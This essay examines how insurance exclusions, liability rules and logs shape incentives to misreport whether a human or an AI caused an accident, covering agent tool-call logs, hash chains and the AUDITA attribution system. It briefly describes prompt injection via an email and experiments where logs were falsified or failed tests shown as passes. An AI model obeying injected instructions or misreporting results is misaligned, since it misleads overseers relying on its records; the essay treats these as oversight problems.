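Checks are expensive and miss a lot, so many people welcomed a 2012 paper that seemed to offer a free alternative. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that a car insurer's customers declared about 10% more miles when they signed the form before filling it in than when they signed it afterwards. Higher mileage usually means a higher premium, so the customers who signed first looked more honest. In 2020 the same researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect in new experiments. A year later, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000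 miles as 10,000, and hardly anyone had driven more than 50,000, a pattern that real mileage doesn't follow. The journal retracted the paper.

It is still disputed who fabricated the numbers. The co-author who had obtained the file from the insurer denied fabricating them, and the insurer said the data had changed after it handed them over. People still cite the paper in advice on how to design forms that encourage honesty, but it provides no evidence that signing at the top makes insurance customers more truthful.

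### Safer driving and truer reports

Insurers can also collect their own data. Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount for letting it briefly track their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became 30% safer while the tracking lasted. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) reports that their premiums fell and the insurer's profits rose.

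These findings are about how people drive, not how honestly they report accidents. A driver who brakes earlier has fewer accidents, but he may describe each one as falsely as before. To measure truthfulness, researchers would have to compare what people say about similar accidents. They could repeat Dionne and Gagné's comparison of deductibles among drivers who have a recording device. If the device has the same effect as a witness, drivers should exaggerate their losses less, or not at all, in accidents that nobody else saw.

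Dashcams would make a poor test, because people who expect to tell the truth have more reason to buy one. Owners can also hand over a recording that helps them and withhold one that doesn't. Crash recorders that come with the car avoid the first problem, but they can't deter drivers who are sincerely mistaken, as most of the Toyota drivers seem to have been.

### When the cover depends on who erred

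None of these studies involved a customer who falsely blamed an AI system or hid its role. Until recently, few customers had an insurance reason to do either. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under what *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber, professional and general liability policies cover it without mentioning AI. Several of its authors work for insurers or brokers, who would profit from a market in separate AI cover.

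Bauer (2026) notes in *Insuring the Fallback* that general liability forms began to carry optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so only some policies have them. Meanwhile, other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI failures.

Suppose a caterer has a chatbot write the allergen labels for a wedding, and an employee prints them. One label omits sesame, and a guest who ends up in hospital claims $200,000. The caterer's deductible is $5,000. What she pays depends on her cover and on who left out the sesame:

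| The caterer's cover | If the chatbot did | If the employee did | Account that saves her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy that doesn't mention AI | $5,000 | $5,000 | Neither |
| General policy that excludes AI | $200,000 | $5,000 | Human error |
| AI policy that excludes human error | $5,000 | $200,000 | AI error |
| Both of the last two | $5,000 | $5,000 | Neither |

Under the second policy, the caterer saves $195,000 if the insurer believes that the employee left out the sesame while retyping the label. If a false claim carries a penalty of $50,000, lying pays unless the insurer catches about four lies in five. Under the third policy, the sums are the same, but the caterer profits from the opposite lie.

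She may not need to lie. If the employee printed the label without checking it against the recipe, she can leave out the chatbot and truthfully report that an employee failed to check a label. Whether this works depends on the questions on the claim form and how the exclusion defines a cause. If the policy excludes any loss to which AI contributed, her claim would fail if the insurer learned of the chatbot, but she would also have more reason to hide the chatbot's part.

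The human-error account requires someone to have made the error, so the employee may be blamed for an omission that was not his. He would then be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, except that blaming him would protect an insurance payout rather than a technology's reputation. The guest has little reason to object, because if the caterer cannot pay the $200,000 herself, the guest also does better if the insurer believes the error was human. Only the insurer has a financial reason to dispute the story.

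The insurer may also be tempted to give a false account, because after a human error it saves $195,000 if it can blame the omission on the chatbot. If the caterer holds both kinds of policy from different companies, she has no reason to misdescribe anything, but each insurer gains by attributing the omission to the cause that the other covers. The guest may wait a long time while they argue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that critics have also found cases in which insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information.

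Some exclusions would even give companies a reason to blame themselves. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures at AI model suppliers, because three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments and one fault could affect many customers at once. A deployer with such a policy would rather say it had set up the model badly than say the model was faulty.

The same report recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This could be worthwhile for the caterer's claim. If the forensic report costs $30,000 and exposing a false account saves $195,000, ordering one pays for itself on average when more than 15% of such accounts are false. On a $20,000 claim, the insurer could save only $15,000, so it would never order one.

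Insurers could use the Quebec method to estimate how often this happens. When an AI exclusion takes effect, they could compare the causes that customers report before and after, and do the same for customers whose policies did not change. A sudden rise in reported human error among the first group would be suspicious, since an exclusion doesn't itself make employees more error-prone. But some firms will respond to an exclusion by giving the work back to people, who then make real mistakes. To distinguish those firms from the ones that only changed what they reported, insurers would need to know how much each firm still used AI.

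## How liability rules change the incentive

An insurance exclusion can make one cause of an accident much cheaper to report than another. The legal rules for dividing a loss can do the same, even for people without insurance.

Suppose a florist makes deliveries with a pavement robot that mostly drives itself, though she can take over from a tablet. One evening it rolls off the kerb in front of a cyclist, and the crash costs him $100,000. The florist may have steered badly, the maker may have sold her a faulty robot, and the cyclist may have been riding without lights.

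### Dividing a loss of $100,000

American states differ in how they treat a victim who was partly at fault. The cyclist could recover these amounts:

| Rule | 1% at fault | 49% | 50% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars a claim | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Half of the fault bars a claim | $99,000 | $51,000 | $0 | $0 |
| More than half bars a claim | $99,000 | $51,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| No bar | $99,000 | $51,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |

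Where a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing, raising the cyclist's share from 49% to 50% saves the defendants $51,000, while raising it from 48% to 49% saves them only $1,000. In the combine model, a lie is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below the amount saved divided by the sum of that amount and the penalty. Suppose the florist is the only defendant, the penalty is $20,000, and a false story about the cyclist would add one point to the cyclist's fault. The story is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below about 72% when that point takes him from 49% to 50%, but only if it is below about 5% when the point takes him from 48% to 49%. Where any fault bars a claim, the first point saves the whole $100,000, so even a tiny mistake by the victim is worth inventing. Mock jurors seldom moved a victim across such a line, but a defendant has much more reason to try.

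States also differ in how they divide damages between defendants. Suppose the cyclist did nothing wrong, the florist bears 99% of the fault and the maker bears 1%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the maker pays $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the full $100,000 from either defendant, and whichever one pays must try to recover the other's share. If the florist has no money, the maker ends up paying the full $100,000.

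When each defendant owes only its own share, the maker saves $1,000 for every point of fault it moves to the florist. If she can't pay, the cyclist loses that money, so he has a reason to defend the person who hit him. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had the same reason to defend McGee, who had already settled, because Tesla would owe them more if the jury blamed him less. Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million in compensatory damages, less a credit for that settlement, instead of about $43 million.

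Joint and several liability gives the cyclist a reason to look for any fault in a defendant with money. If the florist is broke, the maker gains nothing by reducing its share from 10% to 1%, but it saves $100,000 by reducing it to zero. The maker therefore has a strong reason to deny everything, including small faults it would otherwise admit. Some states apply the rule only to defendants with a large share of the responsibility, which in Texas generally means more than half. If the florist is broke there, the maker saves $50,000 by cutting its share from 51% to 50%.

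### Who should pay when an expert follows an AI

Economists have also asked which defendant the law should make liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert choosing between a safe activity and a risky one, such as a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an established drug or operate. Operating earns her more but harms some patients. An AI can advise her, but it sometimes hallucinates, and then its advice is no better than a coin toss.

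First, chance determines whether the operation would harm this patient, but nobody can see whether it would. The developer then decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. The doctor sees the price but has to infer the accuracy, and decides whether to buy the AI. If she does, she reads its advice, decides whether to pay for a check that may expose a hallucination, and chooses a treatment.

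In the paper's numerical example, with amounts interpreted as thousands of dollars, a doctor earns $4,000 from operating. The operation harms 30% of patients, and each harm costs the patient $20,000 and the doctor $4,000 in lost reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

If the doctor is liable, operating without advice would cost her an average of $7,200, so she prescribes the drug. An AI is useful to her only if its advice is good enough to change her mind. If the developer is liable for harm that follows from its AI's advice, operating on that advice has an expected cost to her of $1,200, so she operates whenever the AI recommends it and never checks. This gives her an extra reason to adopt the AI, because she can shift the cost of harm to the developer without lying. She would pay up to $1,400 even for an AI that just tossed coins, because half the time it would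 recommend the operation and free her from liability.

The developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't sell the coin-tossing AI, which would cost it an average of $3,000 in damages, more than the doctor would pay. Developer liability can therefore reduce adoption. A mediocre AI might be worth using if the doctor checked it carefully, but selling it is unprofitable when the doctor has no reason to check.

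De Chiara and colleagues also mistakenly argue that a doctor who cares a lot about her reputation may avoid the AI under developer liability because she knows she won't check it. But if using the AI with checks is worthwhile when she pays for the harm, it must also be worthwhile when somebody else does. Their proof requires checks to catch a minimum share of hallucinations, and in the range they specify, that minimum is at least 100%. For instance, if a check cost $1,000 and the damage to her reputation were $16,000, the check would have to catch 106% of hallucinations.

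Operator liability has a different weakness. Since the doctor can't see how much the developer has invested, she won't pay more for a better AI, and a developer that never pays damages has no reason to improve it. Working through the numerical example at different starting levels of accuracy gives this pattern:

| How often the AI hallucinates before new investment | If the doctor is liable | If the developer is liable | Better rule |
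|---|---|---|---|
| Over 86% | No sale | No sale | No difference |
| 77% to 86% | Sale, with checks | No sale | Doctor liable |
| 35% to 77% | Sale, with checks | Sale, no checks, AI improves | Doctor liable |
| 11% to 35% | Sale, with checks | Sale, no checks, AI improves | Developer liable |
| Under 11% | Sale, no checks | Sale, no checks, AI improves | Developer liable |

"Better" means a higher combined profit for the developer and the doctor after compensating patients. Operator liability is better only where it leads the doctor to check an AI that needs checking. The percentages depend on invented numbers, but the paper proves that developer liability is always better once the AI is accurate enough. This result depends heavily on the developer's investment being hidden from the doctor. If the doctor could see the AI's true accuracy, she would pay for improvements, and operator liability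 would give both parties the right incentives.

The law could instead make the doctor liable unless she checks the advice. But if a court can verify only that she checked, she can find a hallucination, keep quiet and operate anyway. In the example, this earns her an average of $2,800, while the developer pays for the harm.

She may also check just to shift liability. Suppose the AI recommends a low-risk treatment that she would choose anyway, with a 2% chance of causing $20,000 of harm. Checking spares her the damages only if she misses the hallucination. A check that catches 20% of hallucinations therefore saves her an average of $320, while one that catches 80% saves her only $80. If each check costs $200, she will use only the less accurate one. A deployer whose liability depended on human review would have a similar reason to employ a clerk who approves forty payments in a morning.

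### When users trust the AI too much

The doctor in this model works out the AI's accuracy correctly. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study users who overestimate it. They find that making the user fully liable is best when users don't have this bias. Their result differs from that of De Chiara and colleagues because they assume that buyers can tell when an AI gets better. The maker can then charge for improvements, so it doesn't need the threat of damages to improve the AI.

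Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time but its users think it is wrong 10% of the time. They see only half the benefit of using their own judgment, so they put too little effort into it even if they have to pay for every mistake. Their misperception also affects how much the maker invests in accuracy. If the maker cut the error rate from 20% to 10% but users thought it had fallen from 10% to 7%, it could charge for only three points of a ten-point improvement, so it would invest too little. If users exaggerated the improvement, the maker could overcharge for it and would invest too much.

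Giving the maker part of the liability can help because it then pays for errors its customers overlook. But it also leaves users with less to lose, which may further reduce their effort. Obidzinski and Oytana show that sharing liability is better only under certain conditions. A legislature would need to know how much users overestimate each system and how their beliefs change as it improves, which would be difficult.

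Maker liability can also price some people out of self-driving cars. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives an example in which drivers become less attentive as the car drives itself more. A car that handles 80% of situations is better for society than one that handles 40%, but it costs more to develop. If users pay for all accidents, the maker earns 11 from the 40% car and 7 from the 80% car, so it builds the 40% car. If the maker pays, it loses 1 on the 40% car and earns 1 on the 80% car. But it can then earn 2 by raising the price so much that only the three quarters of customers who understand the danger of their own inattention will buy, which leaves the rest driving ordinary cars.

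### Liability that follows control

A rule that makes people pay only for what they control can reward them for giving up control, even though it seems fair. Suppose the letting agency removes the clerk's "approve" button and lets its AI agent send payments directly. Mistakes become more likely, yet the agency can now truthfully say that none of its staff could have stopped a particular payment. A court can avoid this by asking whether the agency could reasonably have kept control.

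*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a stricter rule, modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which keepers of dangerous animals can be strictly liable. Users who knew that an AI agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for the harm it caused, whatever they intended. Losing control would be a reason for liability instead of an excuse. But the paper concedes that if an agent misbehaves rarely and at random, its user can hardly know that it is dangerous. The parties would argue about what the user knew, and users would have a reason to avoid learning whether their agents are dangerous.

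### California bans one excuse

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred the simplest way of blaming an AI in court. People sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Few defendants seem to have tried this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no examples of it succeeding and cites only one attempt, the Air Canada chatbot case, where the tribunal interpreted the airline's argument as such a defence. The law may matter more as AI agents do more without supervision.

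Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as banning any evidence about an AI's behaviour. According to a California Legislature analysis (2025), amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

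The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes an earlier analysis saying that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The law as passed makes an important exception by expressly allowing evidence of foreseeability. The maker of the florist's robot may not argue that the robot drove into the road by its own decision, but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that it would mistake a wet kerb for a ramp, or that the florist should have stopped it.

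TechNet also objected that the bill might impose strict liability. The Assembly committee rejected this objection because victims still have to prove their whole case. The law doesn't determine who should be blamed instead of the AI, and mock jurors sometimes blamed the user or the victim.

### Colorado divides fault between companies

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the same start date.

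Colorado's new AI law divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed when someone sues over discrimination under the state's existing laws. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. The law does not expand existing joint and several liability.

Suppose a bank decides who gets a loan using a tool designed to detect forged payslips, and the tool wrongly rejects many applicants of one ethnic group. The developer can escape liability by showing that it didn't intend the tool to be used this way. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly in their documents while their salespeople suggest broader ones. The bank, in turn, has a reason to remember a sales call as a recommendation to use the tool for loan decisions. Emails and training materials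 would be better evidence of the intended use than either side's memory, and so would proof that the developer knew how its customers were using the tool.

The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for that other company's own discriminatory acts or omissions. Without this rule, a large developer could make the bank pay both companies' shares, and the court's division of fault would hardly matter to the developer.

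The state may enforce the rules leniently at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that the plan isn't binding and doesn't define the phrase. The plan would also reward companies for presenting deliberate violations as carelessness.

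### The EU makes silence expensive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The rules from 1985 continue to govern earlier products.

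Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but the directive makes this easier. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during normal use or did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

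Tesla would have risked more under the duty to disclose in the dispute over its crash data, where the judge only made the company reimburse the plaintiffs' costs. Under the directive, a company that failed to produce such data after a court order would risk losing the argument about the defect itself. The failure need not be deliberate, so a company would also have a good reason to search harder for the data.

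The directive also gives manufacturers less reason to blame an operator. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an accident, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some from the third party. If the florist's robot was defective, its maker could not reduce the cyclist's compensation by proving that the florist steered badly, but it could by proving that the cyclist was careless. If the florist were the one injured, her own carelessness would count against her, so the maker would have as much reason to blame her as before.

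Much of the harm discussed so far would fall outside the directive. It covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The farmer could not use it to claim for his pumping station, and a tenant could not use it to recover a deposit sent to the wrong account. A separate proposal would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators, according to De Chiara and colleagues, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Victims may therefore find it easier to sue over a defect than over a deployer's carelessness, which gives them a reason to blame the product when both contributed.

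### Britain protects the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the handover problem. While an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

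The car can signal the person to take over, but it has to give enough warning. The person is protected until the warning period ends, and after that he is responsible even if he hasn't touched the controls. Avery's participants didn't excuse a driver who had only just received control, but the act does, so a company can no longer make him criminally responsible just by announcing a handover at the last second.

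This makes a few seconds matter a great deal. A driver who was steering gains by saying that the car was driving itself, and a company gains by saying that the warning period had already ended. The act therefore makes it a crime for companies to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold it in certain circumstances. It also restricts marketing that could make people think an unapproved car can drive itself.

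The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay compensation when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. Ordinary motor insurance covers accidents caused by a human driver, so an injured pedestrian can usually collect from the same insurer either way. The insurer and the maker may still argue about who was in control, but both can afford an investigation, and the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the result.

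The 2024 act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. Its protection does not cover driver assistance that a person has to supervise, so a British driver using such a system would be responsible for a crash like the one in Katy, whatever the software was doing.

### Does strict liability end blame-shifting?

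Under strict liability, the combine's maker has to pay for every accident its machine causes, so it gains nothing by falsely claiming that it tested the steering carefully, at least when the farmer wants only compensation. Neither side needs to pay experts to argue about how much testing was reasonable.

Strict liability can make some false accounts more profitable. Suppose a harvest contractor injures himself while steering and blames the machine. The injury costs him $80,000. If the maker were liable only for carelessness, and courts found carelessness in half of the accidents they attributed to the machine, his story would be worth an average of $40,000. With a $20,000 penalty, lying would be profitable unless the chance of being caught was above 67%. Under strict liability, the story is worth the full $80,000, and the threshold rises to 80%. The maker also has more to gain from denying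 that the machine was steering or from alleging misuse.

American courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for many product defects since the 1960s, but the parties can still dispute whether a defect existed, whether it caused the harm and whether the user caused the accident instead. Toyota and its customers fought over whether software or the driver had opened the throttle, and Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame.

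A legislature could go further and make the maker pay for every accident involving its combine, whoever was steering. The contractor would then have no financial reason to lie about who was in control, but also none to steer carefully. Careful contractors would pay higher prices to cover the accidents of reckless ones. A driver who faced prison or dismissal would still have a reason to blame the machine.

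People could still exaggerate their losses. Workers' compensation generally pays for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault, but doubts about hard-to-diagnose injuries remained in Quebec.

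## What logs can settle, and who should keep them

Most liability rules depend on facts, such as who was steering or when a warning began. Checking a log can often establish these facts far more cheaply than examining the wreckage, and in the combine model people lied less when checks were cheaper. But a log helps only if it covers the relevant moments and its keeper cannot leave things out undetected.

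### What a car records

American law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder, but 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had one, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024). The recorder continuously overwrites its data and saves them only after a serious event, such as a crash that sets off an airbag. It must store 15 kinds of data. For three of them (speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on), it keeps two readings a second for the five seconds before the crash.

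A five-second recording is often too short. In a study that NHTSA commissioned, recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 64% of crashes at junctions and 88% of those where the car left the road. A driver who rolled through a stop sign and then braked hard might look careful in a record that begins after the sign. A recorder that takes two readings a second can also miss a foot slipping quickly from one pedal to the other.

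A new rule will therefore require ten readings a second for 20 seconds. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed it after carmakers objected to the schedule. The rule will apply to a quarter of each large maker's cars with recorders from September 2028, and to all of them from September 2031.

Neither version requires the recorder to store whether driver assistance was on. The NTSB told NHTSA that investigators need more data to understand crashes involving such systems, and NHTSA replied that it might address this in a later rule. The required data could confirm that the accelerator was floored in the Katy crash, but could not show whether Full Self-Driving was engaged.

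Some countries require a separate record of who was driving, kept by a data storage system for automated driving. It logs time-stamped events instead of a series of pedal readings. United Nations Regulation 157 requires one in cars that can drive themselves within a lane until they prompt the driver to take over. The storage system must record each time the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and each time the driver overrides it.

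Germany added a similar duty to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The car must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, or when the system asks the driver to take over or develops a fault. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for these data to reach anyone who needs them for a legal claim. The act requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

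Suppose such a list shows a takeover request at 18:04:10, the driver steering at 18:04:14 and a collision at 18:04:15. The driver had four seconds of warning, then one second of control before the collision. An event data recorder would also show how he used the pedals, but its data alone could suggest that he had been driving the whole time.

Both rules cover only systems that take over the driving, so they exclude supervised ones such as Autopilot, which cause many of the American disputes. The engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt IEEE's standard for these records. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it was amending, but it is taking part in talks on an international rule.

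### Switching off just before impact

In June 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles or other stationary vehicles at the roadside. On average, Autopilot had disengaged less than a second before the first impact, and many drivers could not begin to brake in that time. Saying that Autopilot was off when such a car crashed would be true but very misleading.

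A system may switch off because the driver braked or grabbed the wheel, or because it can't handle what is ahead, so the finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to escape blame. In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. The finding doesn't clear the drivers either, because where NHTSA had video, the hazard would have been visible for an average of eight seconds.

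NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reporting uses a longer window, requiring companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before them. NHTSA kept this window when it amended the order in 2025. Disengaging the system at the last second therefore doesn't exempt a crash from reporting. But the reports would also include a crash in which the driver switched the system off 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light, so the number of crashes a company reports doesn't show how many its system caused.

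To divide the blame, investigators need to know who had control when the crash could still have been avoided. If the car needed three seconds to stop, the important log entry is the one from three seconds before impact. They also need to know whether the driver had received a warning by then.

### What an AI agent's log needs

The letting agency's dispute is about a choice between two bank accounts, which leaves no skid marks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, suggest examining each tool call, the moment when an agent asks another program to do something. For each one, they ask whose authority the agent used, for what task and within what limits. To distinguish a user's order from the system's own choice, a log needs at least five fields:

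| Field | Entry in the deposit case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The tenant's message, with an account number ending in 41 | Whether she mistyped it |
| Permissions | The agent may prepare payments; a manager switched off the warning for similar names on 3 May | Who removed a safeguard |
| Tool call | A request to pay £1,800 to an account ending in 86 | What the agent tried to do |
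| Result | The database returned two tenants with similar names | Whether the agent chose badly or received bad data |
| Approval | The clerk's identity, the time and the screen he was shown | Whether he could have seen the account number |

Each missing field lets somebody give a false account. Without the instruction, for example, the agency can blame the tenant's typing, and without the result, the maker can blame the agency's database.

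*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a longer list that includes the software versions in use, which could show whether the clerk was confusing the current screen with last month's. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because that reasoning differs between models and raises privacy concerns. Its "intent" field holds the action the model proposed, so the user's own words would need a separate field.

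The log should also separate the user's words from text the agent read from other sources. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and an agent that opens it may carry out the instruction with the user's authority. If the log mixes the two kinds of text, the attacker's instruction may look like the user's.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Whoever keeps the log may later want to alter it. A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in a hash chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before it.

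A toy version needs only arithmetic. To get each new fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 3 (starting from zero), add the number in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The last column shows what the fingerprints would be if someone changed the 86 in the second entry to 41, so that the agent seemed to have chosen the right account:

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | After the change |
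|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tenant gives an account ending in 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 2. The agent prepares a payment to an account ending in 86 | 86 | 15 | 67 |
| 3. The clerk approves it at 10:42 | 1042 | 20 | 79 |

The original second fingerprint is 15, because 3 × 41 + 86 = 209, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 97. After the change, the second fingerprint should be 67, so the entry no longer matches the recorded 15. If the forger replaces the 15 with 67, the third fingerprint should be 79, so the recorded 20 is now wrong. The forger can recalculate that one too, but anyone who kept a copy of the original 20 will notice.

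The toy version is easy to cheat because changing 86 to 183 leaves every fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

The outside copy is still essential. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain chain exposed nine of the ten changes but missed the change to the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. They closed this gap by sealing entries in batches. A dishonest company could also keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. Their system detected this only if the company had already published its fingerprints on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls.

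### Why an intact log may be incomplete

A hash chain protects *log integrity*, which means that nobody can change recorded entries without detection. It does not ensure *log completeness*, which means that the log contains everything relevant. If the agency's software never records that the database returned two similar names, the chain will still be valid.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this limit. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the agent's log shows three approved emails. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a fourth, unapproved email and not logged it, so no method that reads only the log can tell whether it did. One proven unapproved email would refute the company's claim, but to support the claim, the company needs a record from someone else that would have shown any unapproved email.

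In one of Zhao's invented examples, the mail server provides that record. It shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or an employee may have sent it from the same account, so even the second record doesn't settle whom to blame.

Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on aider, a coding tool, by altering the program that passes messages to the AI model and writes the log. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain missed these changes because the program computed the hashes from entries that were already false.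 The outside log held the actual messages, so the false entries could be checked against it.

This was the easiest of their tests, because they knew beforehand what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparing the logs before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set of records, it detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. The researchers reduced those 37 false alarms to one only after reading the records and adding exemptions. In a real dispute, each false alarm could lead to someone being wrongly accused of tampering.

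Some gaps are accidental. SWE-agent, another coding program, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. A company that relied on such a record could give a false account of the model's behaviour in good faith.

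Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues had twenty volunteers read genuine records and records in which one detail had been carefully changed, with three volunteers reading each record. A majority of the three noticed the change in 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones. The best of three AI models detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine records.

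Even an outside log can fail to reveal a false result if it covers only messages to and from the model. In 14 further runs, the researchers set the software to change any failed test to a pass before the model saw the result. The false result appeared in both logs, so anyone comparing them might have blamed the model for reporting a success that never happened. A separate record of how the test program had ended revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

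Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen systems for building agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### How an innocent party can answer a false accusation

*AUDITA*, published in August 2026, combines this kind of record with rules for assigning responsibility among AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each party signs its messages with a secret digital key and cites the earlier messages it acted on. Somebody must also register each party's duties in the system in advance. After an accident, the system first discards commands whose effects never reached the scene. It then re-runs events without particular commands to see whether the harm would still have happened. It finds a party culpable only if that party's own signed conduct broke a duty and helped cause the harm.

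Suppose a warehouse cart crushes a technician's foot, and the cart's supplier blames a robot arm that had just signalled "crate ready". Someone at the supplier had secretly programmed the cart to drive at full speed whenever it received that signal. The accident would not have happened without the signal, so the arm was one of the causes. But the arm was supposed to send the signal when a crate was ready, and the record shows that one was. The arm's owner can therefore admit that the arm played a causal role and still refute the accusation.

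In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the innocent party was always a cause, but the system never found it culpable. Forged messages did not change the verdict, whereas the same forgeries in an unsigned log framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, *AUDITA* blamed nobody. AI models that judged the same accidents always named someone, even though their prompt offered "none" as an answer.

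These guarantees require that investigators can re-run the software exactly, that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a key. The first condition is a problem for disputes that involve people, because an investigator can re-run the agency's software but can't re-run the clerk to find out whether he would have approved a different payment. The second is often unrealistic, since people also have unrecorded conversations. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, the system missed some of the responsibility, though it still didn't assign anyone too much blame.

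The system loses its advantage on ordinary logs. On 184 existing logs that nobody could re-run, a simplified version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, slightly less often than AI models that simply read the logs. The system also cannot restore deleted messages. It reports the gap and names whoever wrote the missing message, even if someone else deleted it.

### When silence looks guilty

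A party with a favourable log will usually want to show it. Suppose four crane operators have each dropped a load, and their logs show that their shares of the fault are 0%, 30%, 60% and 90%. An insurer who knows these four figures, but not whose they are, would assume an average of 45% for each operator who doesn't publish his log. The first two therefore publish theirs. The average for the other two is now 75%, so the operator with 60% publishes as well, and the insurer can infer that the last operator's share is 90%. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this unravelling in 1981.

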